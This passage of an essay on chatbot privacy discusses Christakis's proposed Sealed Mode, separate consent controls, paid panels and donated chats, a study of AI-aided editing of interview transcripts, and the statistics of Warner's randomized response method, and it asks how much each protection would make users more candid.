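Christakis proposes a more visible protection called Sealed Mode, a clearly labeled part of a chatbot where users could discuss subjects such as health. The provider would not train on these chats, use them for advertising or let them affect replies elsewhere. It would delete them on a strict schedule, minimize human review, and use encryption so that the limits would not depend on its promises alone.

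Sealed Mode fits what users say they want better than an ordinary training opt-out does. In the UK survey by Malki and colleagues, more people worried about employees reading their chats than about the chats being used for training. The rationale is plausible, but Christakis says the recommendations still need testing, so Sealed Mode's effect on candor is unknown.

The hard part is reconciling a sealed chat with safety monitoring, which Christakis intends to preserve. Software could still detect a crisis and change the assistant's reply, but a responsible company would want a person to check the conversation before referring it to the police. Letting reviewers open any flagged chat would require users to trust the software not to flag theirs, while letting them open none would give people planning violence an obvious place to do it. In a workable version, the company would probably let reviewers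 open a chat only for dangers on a short, published list, and would tell users this before they start typing.

Sealed Mode would also do little to improve training. Maya might finally mention driving to work and get much better advice, but OpenAI could not train on that conversation. The ordinary logs might also become less representative, because the most sensitive conversations would move to Sealed Mode.

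Asking for consent to each use separately could keep more of that data. Christakis recommends separate controls for training, analytics and safety, and wants companies to stop treating a click on a thumbs-up as permission to override an opt-out. Users could then allow training on their chats but not let staff read them to improve the product. Alzughbi and colleagues found that people cared far more about staying anonymous than about training, so some might well choose this.

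Safety scanning can't be fully optional, since the people a company most needs to find would switch it off. But the company could scan every chat for imminent danger and ask permission before using anything it finds for training or product research. Christakis also suggests telling users, where feasible, when staff have reviewed a conversation. Users would then know about a review rather than vaguely suspect one, though a company would have to delay the notice if it might alert someone dangerous. Evidence from consent forms suggests that many users would click past requests for permission, so separate consent may do more to respect people's wishes than to change what they type.

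### Panels, donated chats and edited transcripts

A company could also collect its most detailed data from a small group that has knowingly agreed to provide it. It could pay a panel of users to rate replies to their own problems, answer follow-up questions and report a month later whether the advice worked. Or it could ask people to donate past chats, as Karnam and colleagues did.

Both methods still tend to miss the most private people, and paying more may attract people who need money rather than people with secrets. A panel's main advantage is that researchers know whom they invited, so they can compare those who joined with those who refused and see how much weighting might help.

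People might share more if they could review their words before submitting them. *Disclose with Care* tested this with 188 American adults. A chatbot interviewed them about using AI in job interviews, including any use they had hidden. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups: 66 submitted their transcripts unchanged, 62 could edit theirs freely, and 60 could edit theirs with help from a language model that highlighted identifying details. With one click, people in the third group could replace a detail with a label, such as "[NAME1]" for a name, or make it vaguer, so that a named school district became "school district." Both editing groups knew before the interview that they would be able to edit.

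| | No editing | Free editing | AI-aided editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying details per message in the final transcript | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Change in identifying details through editing | – | Up 2.6% | Down 41.2% |
| Answer quality (0 to 8) | 4.92 | 5.24 | 4.95 |

Editing with AI removed a large share of the identifying details, while free editing slightly increased them because some people added to their answers. About 71 percent of the AI-aided group reduced their identifying details, compared with 23 percent of the free-editing group.

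The difference between the final transcripts overstates the effect of editing. If a 41.2 percent cut left 0.107 private details per message, the AI-aided group had written about 0.18 before editing, already well below the other two groups. This could be due to chance, or people who knew an AI would check their transcript for private details may have written more carefully from the start, which would be a small chilling effect of the protection itself. The 41.2 percent figure avoids this problem because it compares people's transcripts before and after editing.

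The differences in quality could be due to chance. The scores also don't measure honesty, since a language model rated the answers for relevance, clarity and specificity, and a clear, specific lie would do well on all three. In the free-editing group, three edits changed the answer itself, for example from the year 2018 to 2023. The researchers could not tell whether these edits corrected mistakes or disguised the truth.

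There is also no sign that the option to edit made people more forthcoming. The three groups reported similar comfort with sharing personal information and wrote messages of similar length. The subject was only mildly sensitive, so an effect might still appear with more sensitive ones, such as illness or crime.

After people edited their transcripts, the researchers asked to keep the originals too, and said that refusing would not affect their pay. Everyone agreed, even people who had just removed their employer's name, which makes the edits harder to interpret. These people may have trusted the researchers and wanted to hide the name only from later readers, or they may have clicked on the suggestions just because it was easy.

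An AI company could still use this result by offering the same tool before a conversation enters its training data. It could then keep Maya's account of her drinking without her name or town. This would make the data safer to keep, but it would not recover anything she had decided not to type.

### Adding noise to answers

In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed a different method, randomized response, which lets people answer a sensitive question without anyone else knowing whether a particular answer is true.

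Suppose researchers ask drivers whether they have driven after drinking too much in the past month. Each driver secretly tosses two coins. Anyone who gets two heads, which happens a quarter of the time, gives the opposite of the true answer. Everyone else answers truthfully. If Maya, one of the drivers, says "yes," the researchers can't be sure whether she did it or just tossed two heads.

The researchers can still estimate the overall rate, because they know how often the coins reverse an answer. If *π* is the true share of drivers who have done it, the expected share of "yes" answers is

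*λ* = 0.75*π* + 0.25(1 − *π*) = 0.25 + 0.5*π*.

If 40 percent say "yes," then *π* = (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.30, so the true rate is 30 percent, apart from chance variation.

The method only partly protects drivers. Of every 1,000 drivers, 300 have done it. Of those, 225 say "yes," as do 175 of the other 700. Someone who says "yes" therefore has a 56 percent chance of having done it, while someone who says "no" has a 12.5 percent chance. If a company asked Maya the same question every week and she tossed the coins again each time, it could work out the truth from the pattern of her answers.

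The main cost is precision. With *n* answers and a probability *P* of answering truthfully, the variance of the estimate is

*λ*(1 − *λ*) / (*n*(2*P* − 1)²).

In this example, that comes to 0.96/*n*. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, it would be 0.21/*n*. Researchers therefore need about 4.6 times as many answers to be equally precise. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points instead of 3. With stronger protection, where people told the truth only 60 percent of the time, researchers would need about 30 times as many answers as with a direct question.

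That tradeoff can be worthwhile, because asking directly may produce a precise but wrong estimate. If half of the 300 guilty drivers denied it when asked directly, the survey would find 15 percent instead of 30, and asking more people would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong figure.

But the method works only if people answer according to the coins. An innocent driver who gets two heads may refuse to say "yes". If 10 percent of all drivers say "no" regardless, the share of "yes" answers falls from 40 to 36 percent. The formula doubles that 4-point error, so the estimate falls from 30 to 22 percent.

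Randomized response suits ratings better than conversations because a thumbs-up can be changed to a thumbs-down. An app could reverse a quarter of ratings at random before sending them, and the company could correct the average for the reversals. In the earlier example, where 48 percent of users preferred style A, the company would expect to record 49 percent. It would need about 10,000 ratings instead of 2,500 to estimate the true share with a standard error of one percentage point. Few people rate anything, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could probably collect that many for broad questions about style, though it could not for a rare kind of conversation.

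A coin toss can't reverse Maya's description of her evenings the way it can reverse a yes-or-no answer. An app could replace some of her words at random, but enough changes to hide the meaning would also make the text useless for training. If the company collects the conversation along with a randomized rating, the randomization hides only whether she liked the reply. The method might help someone who is embarrassed to criticize an assistant or to admit enjoying its flattery, but it won't help someone who is afraid to describe her problem.

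### Why a protection has to be believed

A protection can reduce the harm from a leak even if users have never heard of it, but it makes them more candid only if they know about it and believe it. Suppose 20 percent of users would mention something they now leave out if they trusted a sealed mode. If half of users notice the mode and 40 percent of those believe the company, only 4 percent of all users will say more.

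Users have reason to doubt companies' privacy promises. In 2025, for example, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. Encryption that prevented a company from reading chats would protect them from such an order better than a promise could, but most people can't inspect the encryption and would have to trust someone who had. With randomized response, at least in theory, a person who tosses her own coins doesn't need to trust the company, although she would have to trust an app that tossed them for her.
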